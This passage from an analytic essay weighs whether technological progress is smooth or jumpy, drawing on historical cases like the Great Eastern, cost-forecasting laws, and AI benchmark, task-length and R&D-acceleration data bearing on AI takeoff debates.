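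One argument for the hyperbola is that it removes the jumps in warship size. With straight-line and exponential trends, AI Impacts finds eleven jumps of at least ten years in the capacity of warships and six in their displacement. With the hyperbola it finds none. But the researchers know of no reason why ships should have grown this way, and anyone who trusted the curve in 1855 would have expected ships of unlimited size within 15 years. In 1876 the navy's largest ship measured 8,946 tons, less than half as much as the *Great Eastern*. The exponential is therefore a better guide to what people could have expected, although it misses the acceleration before 1855. If the exponential starts in 1804, when growth was already faster, the *Great Eastern*'s jump falls from 416 years to about 210.

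The other four jumps depend on the curve too. AI Impacts used straight lines for the crossings and an exponential for the ship. Applying its formula to the same start and end points with the other curve gives these results:

| Event | Jump on a straight line, years | Jump on an exponential, years |
|---|---|---|
| First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 | about 200 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 1,800 | 416 |
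| Second telegraph cable, 1866 | 1,335 | about 12 |
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 | about 100 |
| Ballistic missile, 1957 | about 500 | about 30 |

Measured against exponential trends, the second cable and the missile would no longer count as large jumps. The second cable's figure is low because the first cable had greatly raised the growth rate. The missile's figure is based on only eight years of aircraft records, in which speed grew by about 9 per cent a year, but on an exponential through all the crossings since 1841, the missile is about 100 years ahead of trend. All five events remain jumps of at least ten years on either curve, so the evidence that they were abrupt is much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

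Sempere met the same difficulty with the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was only one year ahead of a straight line through the earlier times, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts as equal progress. The straight line is flawed because it would eventually predict negative travel times.

### Sempere's study and the ship's failure

Sempere also studied the *Great Eastern* separately and found a jump of about 41 years. His data cover the length of passenger ships, mostly European ones from the nineteenth century onwards, and he used a second set, of large sailing vessels, as a check. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until the *Oceanic* in 1899.

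His figure is a tenth of AI Impacts' main estimate largely because he counts how long shipbuilders actually took to reach that size, while AI Impacts estimates how long they would have taken at their earlier rate. Ships grew much faster in the late nineteenth century than before, so they reached it far sooner than the earlier trend implied. His method doesn't require choosing a curve, but nobody could have used it in 1858. His result also depends on how size is measured, though less heavily. Another ship surpassed the *Great Eastern*'s gross tonnage in 1901, but none surpassed its capacity for 4,000 passengers until 1913.

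Records for the ancient world are poor, but Sempere mentions the *Thalamegos*, a ship of about 200 BC that was reportedly 115 metres long. No European ship exceeded that length until the *Great Eastern*. He suggests that a single person who explores, or ignores economic incentives, can cause a large jump.

The Great Eastern did badly commercially. Brunel designed the ship to carry passengers to Australia without refuelling, but there was never enough traffic on the route to the East. Its owners put it on the Atlantic instead, where other ships were faster, and they never filled its cargo holds. They had expected to take in $700,000 on the first voyage to America but took in $120,000, while interest on the company's debts came to $5,000 a day. A boiler explosion had already killed six people during the ship's trials. Later a rock tore an 83-foot hole in the outer hull, and no dry dock in the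 United States was large enough for the repair.

The *Great Eastern* was therefore a jump in size but not in value to its owners. Other shipping companies had no reason to match its size until passenger traffic had grown, which may be why its record lasted four decades. The owners sold the ship in 1864. Its huge holds finally proved useful for carrying telegraph cable, and in 1866 it laid the first lasting cable across the Atlantic.

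## Inventions and technologies that improved steadily

The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of the trend in ship size and lost money for years. Some much more famous inventions barely departed from the trends that AI Impacts measured for them. Grace had the impression that an invention's fame was only loosely related to the size of its jump, although nuclear weapons were famous and also made a large jump.

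### The cotton gin, penicillin and printing

Eli Whitney's gin of 1793, which removed the seeds from raw cotton, is often credited with revolutionising the cotton industry. AI Impacts puts it 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. That trend is doubtful, because two obscure gins of 1747 and 1788 each appear more than a thousand years ahead of it, probably because the data lack earlier machines that would fill the gaps. The researchers also found the highest claims for Whitney's original machine hard to believe, so the last credible record before modern times belongs to an improved version from two years later.

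Output figures show even less of a jump from Whitney's gin. American cotton production rose as fast before the gin as after it, and people kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years. The gin may still have caused a sudden, moderate drop in the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, but the team could not determine whether it did.

For penicillin, the team looked at syphilis, one of its main early uses. American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015 show no jump of even ten years' progress. They fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but Grace reports that the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin seems to have worked little better in patients who took it. Its great advantage was being much less unpleasant to take, so more patients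 were likely to get treated. Penicillin might look better on a measure that included how unpleasant treatment was, but nobody has a data series for that. A rough look at the history suggests that treatment was already improving very fast, since doctors had recently been using mercury and deliberate infection with malaria. The syphilis record is weak evidence about infections for which there was no earlier drug.

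Printing did speed up the growth of book production. AI Impacts used estimates of how many books Western Europe had produced in the preceding hundred years, taken every 50 or 100 years from AD 600 to 1800. Output had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the printing press was invented it was doubling every 43. The series also has five jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, two of them after the press was invented. Grace does not count any of the five as robust, because the jump at the time of the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

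In data this sparse, a faster growth rate is again enough to register as a jump. Suppose the doubling time falls from $T_1$ to $T_2$ just after one data point, and the next data point comes $d$ years later. By AI Impacts' formula, the second point is ahead of the old trend by

$$J = d\left(\frac{T_1}{T_2} - 1\right)$$

years. With doubling times of 104 and 43 years and a century between data points, $J$ is 142 years.

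English book prices are harder to interpret. They had been rising, then dropped sharply after the printing press arrived, and Sempere thought the survey should have counted this drop. But a similar drop had apparently followed the change from parchment to paper not long before, so the one after the press is not unusual in the short record that survives.

### Land speed records

The rate of progress changed much more sharply in land speed records than in book production. Jet cars raised the yearly gain from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour, which is about 91 times as fast. At that rate, even a record set six weeks after the previous one would be ten years ahead of the old trend.

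Whether the jet cars made a jump therefore depends on which earlier trend they are compared with. They did not make one against a single straight line through the whole series, because the average rate since the earliest records was far higher than 1.8 miles an hour a year. AI Impacts found four jumps when it used several shorter lines. The first two were the third and fourth jet records, so the earliest jet cars made no ten-year jump even by this method. Grace thinks there is a case for using the shorter trends because they were so well defined, but regards the change of rate as the more basic event.

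Airspeed records changed similarly in 1956, when their average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year. The brightness of artificial light is a more extreme case. The record had been growing by about half a per cent a year until 1943, when argon flashes put it roughly 1,000 years ahead of that trend. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90 per cent a year, mostly because of lasers. One year of growth at the new rate equals almost 130 years at the old one, so nearly any record set after the change would have looked like a large jump. Grace does not count the argon flash as robust.

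Changes like these are a poor reason to expect gradual change in the ordinary sense. Before the first jet car, no one could have predicted from the land speed record alone that progress was about to become ninety times as fast. A forecaster would have had to follow jet engines.

### Particle accelerators and telecommunications

Some of the survey's trends had no jump of ten years. AI Impacts found none in three measures of particle accelerators: the energy they give to particles, the energy available when particles collide, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light. It also found none in the bandwidth-distance product, a measure of how much information a communication link can carry and how far, from 1840 to 2015, a period that runs from early telegraphs to optical fibre. There was also no such jump in optical fibre considered separately from 1975 to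 2000, or in the total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018.

These records of continuity are impressive, but in fast-growing trends only an enormous improvement would amount to ten years of progress. The transatlantic total also combines many cables, so its trend doesn't depend on any single one.

Grace noticed that trends with a consistent shape were less likely to contain jumps. About half of the survey's twenty trends that always looked linear or always looked exponential had a jump, compared with all ten that seemed to switch between the two shapes. Part of this is circular, since a jump makes it harder to fit one curve to the whole series, but it suggests that a long, consistent record is some reason to expect a trend to continue without a jump.

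### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists and engineers have tested whether technology improves steadily on larger collections of data, mostly using costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the inflation-adjusted costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, offshore gas pipelines and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared several formulas for predicting unit costs, including two especially well-known ones.

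Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In its general form, Moore's law says that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$C(t) = C_0\,e^{-mt},$$

where $C_0$ is the starting cost and $m$ the rate of decline. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, replaces time with experience. If $x$ is the number of units that manufacturers have produced so far, then

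$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{-w},$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, and every doubling of $x$ cuts the cost by the same percentage. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of Ford's Model T followed this law quite well.

The two laws make the same predictions if cumulative production grows exponentially. Substituting $x = e^{gt}$ into Wright's law gives a cost that falls at the constant rate $wg$, which is Moore's law with $m = wg$. For example, if cost falls at 10 per cent a year while cumulative production grows at 30 per cent, $w$ is one third, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about a fifth.

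Nagy and colleagues tested each formula by fitting it only to data from before a chosen date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law slightly behind, mainly at long range. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. One formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law gave a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

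The laws are hard to tell apart because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. But they make different predictions about a sudden increase in effort. If production in the example above began to grow by 60 per cent a year, costs would fall twice as fast under Wright's law but no faster under Moore's law. If Wright's law is right, part of the smoothness of past cost curves came from industries that happened to expand steadily. A technology that received a sudden rush of investment could improve much faster from then on without violating any regularity in these data, though this would change its growth rate and need not involve a jump.

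### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used cost data on 53 technologies to ask how far anyone can trust an extrapolated trend. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of cost in year $t$ and $\mu$ its average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. One way to allow for irregular progress is to add a separate disturbance each year to a fixed line:

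$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t.$$

After a bad year, cost goes straight back to the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock $n_t$ shifts the whole future path. Crafts and Mills considered whether British industrial output followed a random walk or returned to a trend, and found that it returned to a curved trend. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk forecasts technology costs better than a trend does, especially a few years ahead, although most of their series are too short for a formal test to settle the question.

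The choice between a fixed trend line and a random walk affects forecasts for solar electricity. Its cost had risen for a few years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues used a fixed line, so they forecast that the cost would drop sharply back to the trend the next year. A random walk forecast would have started from the higher cost and declined from there.

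Errors in a random walk grow for two reasons. The yearly shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimated drift is repeated every year. If shocks have a standard deviation of $K$ and the drift comes from $T$ years of data, a forecast $h$ years ahead has a variance of $hK^2$ from the shocks. The estimated drift has a variance of $K^2/T$, which contributes another $h^2K^2/T$. The typical error in the logarithm of cost is therefore

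$$K\sqrt{h + \frac{h^2}{T}}.$$

Suppose a technology costs 100 today, its cost has been falling at 10 per cent a year, typical shocks are also 10 per cent, and there are 16 years of data:

| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Range of one typical error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 82 to 100 |
| 4 | 67 | 54 to 84 |
| 16 | 20 | 11 to 36 |

The forecaster can be fairly sure that the cost will have fallen a great deal after 16 years, but the top of the forecast range is three times the bottom.

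Real forecasts have similar margins. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Across all their technologies, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. (The abstract calls this 2.5 per cent a year, which is easy to mistake for the growth of the error itself.)

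Technologies can follow consistent trends without improving. Farmer and Lafond point out that the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term direction, and that nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive. Solar modules, by contrast, fell from about $1,910 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Based on the record of other technologies, they estimated about a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Expert forecasts are not necessarily more accurate than such extrapolations. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

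The data include several clear breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond found them neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. Their results also count against frequent jumps. In the invented example, a ten-year jump would require the cost to fall by two thirds in a single year, a shock ten times the typical size. The actual errors, pooled across technologies, fit the model's predicted distribution fairly well, which would be surprising if such falls were common. This evidence is stronger than a smooth-looking chart because the forecasts used no data from the years they predicted.

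### The essay behind Alexander's examples

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander mentions Nintil's examples of smooth progress without describing them. He probably means Nintil's *No Great Technological Stagnation* (2016). Scene Wiki's *Katja Grace*, part of an index to Alexander's blog, preserves the captions of his two technology charts. One is about chess programs, and the other reads "Information technologies over time (Nagy)". The Nintil essay's first charts come from a paper by Nagy on that subject.

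José Luis Ricón wrote the essay to answer a different question, whether technology had stagnated since about 1970, as some economists believed. He collected charts of coal-fired boilers, steam engines, power-station efficiency, solar panels, aircraft fuel use, fusion experiments, and the speed of cars and trains, and saw no general slowdown from the 1970s. But he noted that military aircraft had stopped getting faster, that each newly approved drug cost more than the last, and that some of the other trends were levelling off. He wrote that "progress tends to follow a constant law until it's not possible anymore", and that people then switch to a different technology.

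A reader objected that few of the charts show performance per dollar. A very expensive car can set a record for efficiency without being a better way to get to work. This matters because Christiano's argument is about usefulness and economic effect.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. A plain exponential fitted none of the six, because the doubling times had been getting shorter. They instead fitted a hyperbola, from the same family as Roodman's curve for world output. This is more consistent with Christiano's expectation that growth will keep speeding up than with the "nice smooth exponential curve" that Alexander's readers would naturally see in the chart.

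Two exponentials joined at a bend fitted slightly better than the hyperbola for five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to decide between them. Progress in information technology may have sped up continuously or changed pace abruptly. The economist William Nordhaus had argued for a major break around the Second World War. None of the curves that Nagy and colleagues tried can jump in level, so their comparison does not test for jumps. They also used only the best performance achieved by each date, so the series can never fall and leaves out every machine that failed to set a record.

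### Which technologies get measured

To enter the 2013 collection, a technology needed both cost and production figures for at least ten consecutive years, measured in a unit that stayed roughly comparable throughout. These requirements are sensible for testing forecasts, but they favour smoothness. They would exclude any product that failed within a few years, such as the first Atlantic telegraph cable, which failed within weeks. They also exclude technologies whose purpose changed, and they omit the early years of successful ones, before the market was large enough for somebody to record prices. Nagy and colleagues mention that production rarely fell much in their data, as one would expect from a sample of technologies that survived.

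Other collections have similar origins. Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee gathered most of the series in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* by searching reputable sources for long runs of performance data on as many technologies as they could find. People tend to keep such records for technologies that have been improving for a long time and that somebody still cares about.

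The AI Impacts survey has the opposite bias, because its researchers searched for suspected jumps. Averaging the two kinds of evidence would still not give a fair estimate, since they mostly measure different things. The cost data are good evidence that an established product will keep getting cheaper at roughly its past rate, but much weaker evidence about how a new kind of product arrives, because the price series usually starts after its arrival.

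Ricón accepted this point in a comment below his essay, writing that if something is the first of its kind, "we can't really construct a timeseries". In a later essay, Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, he reported that the trends in batteries and solar panels had continued, and said he would now add the sequencing of single cells, a category that did not exist until 2009. He still left open whether such breakthroughs were becoming rarer.

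## AI progress on benchmarks, task length and economic output

Most of the tests used to track AI progress are only a few years old. Programs quickly become too good for a test to measure further improvement, so few data series last even a decade, with computer chess the main exception.

### Chess ratings and AlexNet

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. In the Elo system it uses, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to take a share of

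$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points in a match, or about two thirds with a lead of 120. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and finds no jump of ten years. The most notable departure was a four-year jump in 2008. The association had moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so part of the jump came from the hardware.

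This series leaves out IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because it was a special machine and the association tests programs on ordinary ones. On the association's list, the best program did not pass the best human's rating until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Machines had been playing at the level of weak humans since 1957 at the latest, so they took about half a century to surpass the best human.

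Christiano often cites chess programs as a case of gradual progress. Yudkowsky points instead to AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players and was far better than earlier Go programs. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano answers that too few people were working on such systems to build the intermediate programs. He expects fewer such jumps once AI attracts trillions of dollars.

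AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, is harder to interpret. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, it mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images. The best program had mislabelled 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet 3 years ahead of the earlier trend when progress is measured by the raw error rate, 4 years ahead by its logarithm and 6 years ahead by its inverse.

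None of these reaches ten years, but no result could have done so on the raw error rate. That rate had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so even a program that labelled every image correctly would have been slightly less than ten years ahead of the trend. On the logarithmic scale, a ten-year jump would have required an error rate below 10 per cent. Only two earlier contests define the trend, so AlexNet's result is very little evidence about whether AI progress is smooth.

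### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, combines many tests into one score so that it can keep comparing models after they have outgrown any single test. Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index with nearly 40 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and predicts a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

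where $\alpha$ measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is much the same formula as Elo's, with benchmarks in place of opponents. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also found that since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, while models without this ability have gained 6.

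Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to four measures of AI capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two independent straight lines predicted those three best. Unlike the segments that Crafts and Mills fitted to British GDP, independent lines don't have to meet, so the result supports a change in growth rate but doesn't rule out a small jump at the same time.

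Progress was also uneven in the earlier period, when the overall rate was 8 points a year. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rises from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It then rises by only 3 to 5 points a year until the middle of 2024. Epoch warns that its estimates before 2023 are very uncertain, and GLaM's range is 89 to 116. Still, part of the acceleration in 2024 may have been a recovery from a slow year.

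### Was the first reasoning model a jump?

The survey's method can be applied to OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, 4.2 points above GPT-4 fifteen months earlier, a rate of about 3.3 points a year. In one edition of the index, o1-preview scored 135.9, and the gain of 5.9 points equals nearly 1.8 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the three months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview leaves a jump of about a year and a half.

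That figure is unstable, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks. In another edition, o1-preview scores 135.2, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from May 2024, scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Previous record | Score of o1-preview | Past rate, points a year | Jump, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 135.9 | 3.3 | about 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 135.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
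| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 135.2 | 8 (Epoch's rate before April 2024) | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.3 | 135.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |

Epoch's range for o1-preview is 129.7 to 139.7, so there may have been no jump. The evidence that progress sped up from 2024 is much stronger because it comes from dozens of later models.

The scores have continued to rise. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, reports a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. GPT-5, released fifteen months earlier, scored 24 points lower, so the average gain was about 19 points a year. One unusually high final score can raise such an average, and it is too early to know whether the pace has changed again.

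A straight line on this index also means less than one on a chart of GDP. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the scale. Five points near 130 and five points near 170 need not represent equal differences in ability. Stretching one end of the scale could make the bend in 2024 sharper or remove it.

### How long a task AI can finish

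METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with more natural units. It records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which ones an AI can finish. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR fits a curve of success against task length and reads the headline figure off it. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

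$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Task length depends heavily on the success rate required. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a task length of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By the formula above, its task length at 90 per cent would be about 7 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would find the system much less capable than the 50 per cent figure suggests.

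The length of task that AI models can complete with 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. Epoch estimates a smaller change, an acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024. The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of period. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) compares two OpenAI models, o1 at 41 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 53 minutes about eleven months later, which implies a doubling time of over five months. Replacing the second model with Opus 4.5, which was released within days of it, gives a doubling time of four months.

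The faster doubling may not last. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that task length doubled every three and a half months only in 2024 and 2025, with growth then returning to its old rate. AI would still be able to do tasks about ten times as long as on the old trend, because a temporary rise in the growth rate permanently raises the level.

METR's latest estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress has stayed smooth. The highest task length for any model had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even after it expanded the task set in January 2026, only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, it fails too few of them for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR could therefore miss a real jump in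 2026, or mistake a few lucky successes for one.

### A threshold for slower technologies

AI Impacts chose its ten-year threshold for a survey that included pyramids and sailing ships. At the earlier rate of 3.3 points a year, o1-preview would have needed to score about 164 on Epoch's index to make a ten-year jump, which is more than the 154 scored by the best model of 2025. With task length doubling every seven months, a ten-year jump means an increase of about 145,000-fold. If one model could handle one-hour tasks, the next would have to handle tasks that take about 70 working years.

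As in other fast-moving fields, the absence of ten-year jumps is therefore almost no evidence that progress is gradual. Even a jump of a year and a half would have been as long as the time between GPT-4 and o1-preview. Comparing a new result with the usual scatter around the trend would be more informative. AI Impacts did something like this informally when it singled out the four-year jump in chess because the rest of the record was so regular.

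Tests with a maximum score bring a different problem, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in March 2026, when the best AI scored 0.5 per cent. By September the best score on a like-for-like setup was 62.7 per cent. There was no earlier trend on this test from which to calculate a jump, and steady progress could produce much the same result. Suppose capability rises by an equal amount each month and the score follows Epoch's formula:

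| Month | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| March | 0.5 |
| April | 1.3 |
| May | 3.4 |
| June | 8.4 |
| July | 20 |
| August | 39 |
| September | 62.7 |

Somebody who checked only in March and September would see the score jump from nothing to most of the test. These intermediate scores are invented, and the real ones rose in steps as companies released new models. But capability increased very fast by this measure, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that AI progress had stalled.

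### Revenue, adoption and output

Economic measures avoid some of these problems, since a dollar is worth roughly the same from one year to the next. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Revenue grew at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that the paper covers.

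Total revenue accelerated even though neither main company's revenue clearly did. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. If one company starts with 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Cotton's rising share affected British output in the same way. Further acceleration depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year now that it is large.

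Adoption has been slower. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Globaia, found that fewer than 10% of companies were still using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in most business functions. US job advertisements asking for skills with agents had risen from almost none before 2024 to about 48,000. Ordinary users may not notice much of the technical progress. Transformer cites a report that OpenAI increasingly found that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because older models could already answer their questions.

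Productivity and GDP have not grown at anything like the rate of AI revenue. World output still grows by about 3 per cent a year, far short of the 19 per cent a year implied by Christiano's four-year doubling. New technologies usually take time to affect GDP, but AI revenue is large enough that its effect would soon be visible if it kept growing this fast. If it were 0.1 per cent of world output and grew eightfold each year, it would add at most 0.7 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 5.6 points in the second.

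### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic has measured how much of its research work its Claude models do. Globaia reports that the share led by Claude rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work and a person approves the result. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude doing more of the work doesn't necessarily speed up the research as a whole, and Anthropic found in September that there had been no sustained doubling of its research pace.

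METR reached a somewhat different conclusion two months later. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing researchers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) give the estimates behind this judgment:

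| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

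METR offered two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic may have lagged behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth. Or its rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. The public record of 19 points a year since GPT-5 is about 1.3 times Epoch's earlier trend, which is closer to the 1.4 figure.

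METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. AI's share is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence.

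A twelvefold gain in one kind of work could in any case produce much less than a twelvefold gain overall. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

A researcher who spends half the day writing code and becomes 12 times as fast at it gets about 1.8 times as much work done. Even instant coding would only double the total. A reader raised this bottleneck in response to METR researcher Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output. Another reader suggested that faster coding mainly lets people test more ideas, without finding good ones any more often.

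It is also unclear whether the change at Anthropic was a one-time jump or a lasting rise in the growth rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Other commentators quoted by Globaia think a one-time jump still fits the data as well as a feedback loop does. If progress stayed at double the earlier rate, 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress at that earlier rate. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect four or five years' worth if each improvement speeds up the next.

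Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

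KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly strong, and METR's access makes it better than anything available from the company alone. But a single doubling over about a year is too short a record to establish a self-reinforcing process.

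### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because, as Alexander describes it, their predictions were the same until the end. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everybody suddenly died. In 2022 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six very hard problems. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits in any year up to and including 2025. Christiano put the chance at no more than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more.

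Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The result had a visible precursor in 2024, when DeepMind's systems came within one point of gold, although some of their solutions took days.

The result favours Yudkowsky only modestly. Both forecasters had thought gold was unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. On this bet alone, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. The bet was also about how soon AI would reach a particular standard in mathematics, so Yudkowsky would have won whether AI got there through a jump or through fast, smooth improvement.

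## What the cases share and what such curves can show

The curves for British GDP, ocean crossings and chess ratings have quite different shapes, and only some of them are smooth. The table compares the main cases. Jump sizes given in years are years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Metric | Jump? | Change of growth rate? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| British total GDP, 1270–1870 | No | Yes, from about 0.5 to 2.4 per cent a year after 1760 | Growing population and a few fast-growing industries |
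| British GDP per head | Yes, in the Black Death | Yes, after 1660 and again after 1820 | Plague, then rising productivity |
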